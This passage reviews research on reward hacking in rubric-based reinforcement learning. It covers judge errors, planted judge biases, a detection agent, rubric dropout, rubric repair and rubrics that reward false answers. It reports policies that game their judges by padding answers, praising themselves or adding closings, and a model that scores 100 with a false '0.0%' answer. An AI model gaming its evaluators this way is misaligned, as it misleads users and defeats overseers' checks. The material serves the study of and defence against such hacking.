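where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A negative weight marks something unwanted, and a response earns those points by avoiding it.

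Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 5 points for the correct dose of a medicine, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and −2 for recommending aspirin. A response that gives the correct dose but doesn't explain when to see a doctor or recommend aspirin scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. An empty response scores 0.2 because it doesn't recommend aspirin.

A rubric score is still a weighted sum, so a response can make up for failing hard criteria by meeting easy ones. Rubrics used in training often have around 30 criteria, but one judge usually checks them all in a single pass, so its biases can affect every item. The judge may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that readers care about. A more accurate judge would wrongly credit fewer criteria, but it wouldn't fix an incomplete rubric.

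### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

To separate these two problems, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The policy answered about 12,500 medical or 19,800 scientific questions, with rubrics from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. A panel of three models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results.

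Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test questions. The researchers then calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria (those the training judge had not credited 25 steps earlier) that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
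| Weak, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The share of rejected credits can rise even if the policy finds no new way to exploit the judge, because when the policy stops improving, correct new credits become rarer and the judge's ordinary mistakes make up more of the total. The scores are clearer evidence of reward hacking. With the weak judge in medicine, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, while the score based on the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher panel scores, but their share of rejected credits also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

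The judges differed in the same way on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. With GPT-4.1 as grader, the original model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge had reached 0.316 by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and a smaller model to sort, by cause, 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit for a criterion. In 36 per cent of cases, the response met only part of the criterion, such as making one of two required statements. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something that the response only implied, or accepted a claim without the required explanation. In the remaining 29 per cent, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as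 many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions for both.

The panel's verdicts are only a substitute for human ones. The researchers tested all the graders against medical and science experts, who had labelled about 3,200 criteria in each subject as met or unmet. On macro-F1, which averages the F1 for the two labels, the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, the strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, and the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong judge therefore agreed with experts about as well as the panel members did. When the panel rejected a criterion that the strong judge had marked as met, either could have been right, so the 15 to 21 per cent may overstate or understate the strong judge's real mistakes. The experts had labelled answers by GPT-4 models, so the test doesn't show how accurate the graders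 are on text from a trained policy.

### A signal for when to stop

Running a panel of three large models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. For each answer $y_j$, they computed the average log-probability per token twice, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it. The signal is the average difference over all $N$ answers,

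$$\Delta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[\ell_{\text{without}}(y_j)-\ell_{\text{with}}(y_j)\big].$$

$\Delta$ is normally negative, because the answers are more probable when the policy is given the rubric. If the average log-probability is −1.2 with the rubric and −1.5 without it, $\Delta$ is −0.3. A value closer to zero means that the policy has learned to write much the same way without the rubric as it would with it.

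Answers written with the rubric in view are a useful standard because the panel scored them much higher than the policy's ordinary answers. In medicine with the weak judge, they scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the ordinary answers never exceeded 0.38. Within each run, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, $\Delta$ peaked in mid-training, close to where the panel's score peaked, while nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop.

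The benefit was modest in these runs. In medicine, for policies of all three sizes, stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ gave a panel score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below the score at the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the peak of the training reward, near the end of the run, gave a score 0.45 to 1.81 points below it. $\Delta$ also can't show what a rubric leaves out, because it measures how close the policy has come to answers written for that rubric. With the strong judge, $\Delta$ kept improving to the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

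### What the rubric leaves out

On 500 prompts, the panel compared the original model with the medical policy trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
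|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the total weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Another 8.6 per cent was for avoiding errors or other faults, since it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

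This encourages padding. For example, a 100-point rubric might give 5 points for each of many facts and 4 for containing no incorrect statement. If a policy adds a paragraph with a 30 per cent chance of supplying one of the wanted facts and a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, on average it gains 1.5 points and loses at most 1.2. Once the answer contains an error, the 4 points are gone, so each further paragraph of this kind gains 1.5 points on average and loses nothing.

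The trained policy's behaviour fits this explanation. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of "include" criteria it met, by weight, rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, and from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent for disclaimers alone. The share of "avoid" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Among answers to the same question, those that met more "include" criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a larger proportion of false claims. Longer answers therefore seem to have had more errors mainly because they made more claims. Nobody tested the explanation directly by training a second policy on rubrics that gave more weight to avoiding faults.

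The result without the rubric also depends on the panel's instructions, which favour the original model's shorter answers. The judges had to rate conciseness and relevance, and to place a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Doctors or patients might have valued completeness more, but no people judged the final answers. The same kind of comparison was much closer on HealthBench questions, where the original was preferred in 57 per cent of the cases in which neither method gave a tie.

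In both subjects, training lowered the overall rating less with the strong judge than with the weak one. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Each setting had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, researchers can't be sure which of a judge's biases a policy is exploiting, or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted a bias of their own. One judge scored each response against the rubric. A second checked for a single irrelevant feature, such as praise for the response itself, and added a bonus if it was present:

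$$r_{\text{training}}=r_{\text{rubric}}+0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Because the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the bonus rose without the rubric score.

They trained Qwen3-4B with four such features on each of two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct (a collection of instruction-following tasks). The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. They count exploitation as starting at the step where both the bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature pass set thresholds.

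| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

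An odds ratio above 1 means that, in the first 60 steps, the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. In both datasets, the policy discovered the features with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature tends to appear in good responses, training reinforces it by accident, which makes it common enough for the policy to discover the bonus. With only three features per dataset, though, a random order would fit this pattern in both datasets one time in 36.

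Exploiting the bonus made the policies worse at their main tasks. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the original model scored 31.7, a policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, and a policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. The damage on VerInstruct did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an LLM judge, where the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the policy trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. A developer who used Arena-Hard as the only held-out check would have chosen the worse policy.

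The researchers also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training records. It sees the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses what changed, and narrows down the step where the change began. With the better underlying model, its estimates of that step were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Two simpler monitors, which examined a fixed sample of steps one at a time, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. A single polite closing looks harmless, and the problem is visible only when nearly every response has one.

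Five of the authors labelled 120 responses, without knowing which training step each came from, to check whether people could recognise the planted features. All five gave the same label to 85 of them. They judged whether a feature was present, not how good the response was. The comparison of detectors covered only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

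### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can learn a trick for one criterion more easily if that criterion counts at every step. In the method of Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, each training step ignores a random part of the rubric. The reward becomes

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k m_k\,w_k},$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if the step keeps criterion $k$ and 0 if it drops it. Every response to the same prompt faces the same reduced rubric, so that the algorithm can compare them fairly. At least three criteria always remain.

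Dropping criteria at random hardly changes what the rubric rewards on average. Suppose one response leads its rivals by 4 points on a single heavy criterion, and another leads by 4 points spread evenly over four criteria. If each criterion has a one-half chance of being dropped, both keep an average lead of 2 points. But the first response's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. A policy therefore gets a noisier signal for exploiting one criterion than for improving on many. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

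They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the trained models' answers to questions from two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, using those benchmarks' rubrics. The table shows each run's best score and its average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Benchmark and policy size | Best, nothing dropped | Best, half dropped | Later average, nothing dropped | Later average, 30% dropped | Later average, half dropped |
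|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8 billion | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 4 billion | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA, 8 billion | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA, 4 billion | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

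The largest gains in the later average were 3.0 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7.0 on ResearchQA. The HealthBench-Hard gain is doubtful. It comes from dropping half the criteria, the only setting that the team ran twice, and the other run averaged 23.1, no better than the run without dropout. The evidence for ResearchQA is stronger because all six runs with dropout had a higher later average than the matching run without it.

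Even there, dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. A developer who stopped the ordinary 8-billion-parameter run at its peak would have had a policy that scored 67.5, ten points above what the run with half the criteria dropped averaged later in training. Finding that peak requires a better judge than the one used in training, or a substitute such as the signal Mahmoud and colleagues propose. Dropout is most useful to a developer who has neither and might therefore train for too long.

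On HealthBench-Hard, dropping 60 per cent of the criteria gave an average of 27.7, compared with 28.2 when none were dropped. Giving more weight to the criteria on which a prompt's responses differ most gave 27.0. Both differences from 28.2 are smaller than the gap between the two repeated runs, so they don't show that either approach is harmful.

Many rubrics state the same requirement more than once. One medical rubric has three criteria that say, in different words, that a certain elbow injury becomes rare after the age of five. If ordinary dropout removes each of two copies with probability one half, it removes the requirement only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, which removes the requirement half the time. In six comparisons, its later averages were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than those of ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point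 difference again comes from the setting with two runs, and in the earlier pair of runs Block Dropout was 1.1 points behind.

Dropout mainly addresses the judge's errors. At step 600 on ResearchQA, GPT-4o-mini credited the largest policy with about 88 per cent of criteria when half the criteria were dropped and 90 per cent without dropout. Claude confirmed 53 per cent with dropout and 46 per cent without, so fewer of GPT-4o-mini's credits were wrong. Dropout can't add a criterion the rubric lacks. Claude also graded from rubrics, so its scores might not reflect faults those rubrics don't cover, such as padding.

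### Repairing rubrics before training

Omissions have to be corrected in the rubric itself. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system that tries to find omissions before any policy can exploit them. Given a prompt and a rubric, one language model writes a response that should meet every criterion but contain a serious fault. A judge checks that the response gets full marks, and another model confirms the fault. The system then revises the rubric and keeps the revision only if the faulty response now loses points and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The cycle runs up to seven times and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

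In one of the paper's examples, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses from nine evaluation sets, where one response in each pair was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics scored the better response higher in 77.1 per cent of pairs, against 74.0 per cent for the best competing method and 70.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The number of criteria per rubric hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists. When the attacking model only described possible faults and didn't write a response, accuracy was 71.7 per cent.

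Policies trained on RubricArmor's rubrics scored highest in 13 of 15 comparisons, across three policies and five measures. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, without human judges. The two exceptions were win rates that did not correct for length or style. RubricArmor led on the corrected versions of both, which suggests that its policies relied less on long or heavily formatted answers. The researchers call this indirect evidence against reward hacking, since they did not follow a training run to see whether quality eventually fell.

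RubricArmor repairs missing or vague criteria, but only those its attacking model can identify. In the main experiments, a single Gemini model wrote the rubrics, attacked them, confirmed the faults and made the repairs, while another model checked the criteria. If the Gemini model has learned something false, it may put it in the rubric and never attack it.

### Rubrics that reward a false answer

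*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models write rubrics that reward false answers. Each of its 169 tasks has a question and a set of documents that does not support the kind of answer requested. One question asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and give no such probability, so the honest answer is that none can be derived from them.

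Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this task that gave full credit on one criterion for the answer "0.0%" because no trial existed, which treats missing evidence as evidence of no effect. Another model, instructed to score as highly as possible, answered "0.0%" and received 100 points out of 100, while the honest answer received 36. The fault lies in the rubric, since even a judge that applied it perfectly would reward the wrong answer.

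Eleven language models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks. A rubric failed if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. A separate model decided whether an answer was dishonest, using a list of permitted and prohibited claims for each task. The failure rate ranged from 8 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 26 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. The study did not train a policy, so it shows that the flaws exist but not how often a policy would find them during training.

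The researchers also chose 45 difficult tasks, on which at least two of three models had already failed. Rubrics based on the lists of permitted claims never failed on these tasks, partly because the same lists determined which answers were dishonest. When an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence was added, the failure rate fell from 36 to 22 per cent for Claude Opus 5, from 42 to 36 for a version of GPT-5.6, and from 67 to 49 for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for testing three models.

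Chance also affects whether a model writes a safe rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 difficult tasks, and on 27 of those tasks some rubrics failed and others didn't. A developer could use a test like this to reject bad rubrics before training, but would need a reliable way to recognise dishonest answers. Qin and colleagues kept 45 attacking answers, their rubrics and their scores the same, and changed only the model that decided whether each answer was dishonest. The failure rate was 33 per cent with Claude Opus 5, 67 per cent with a Gemini model and 76 per cent with GPT-5.6.
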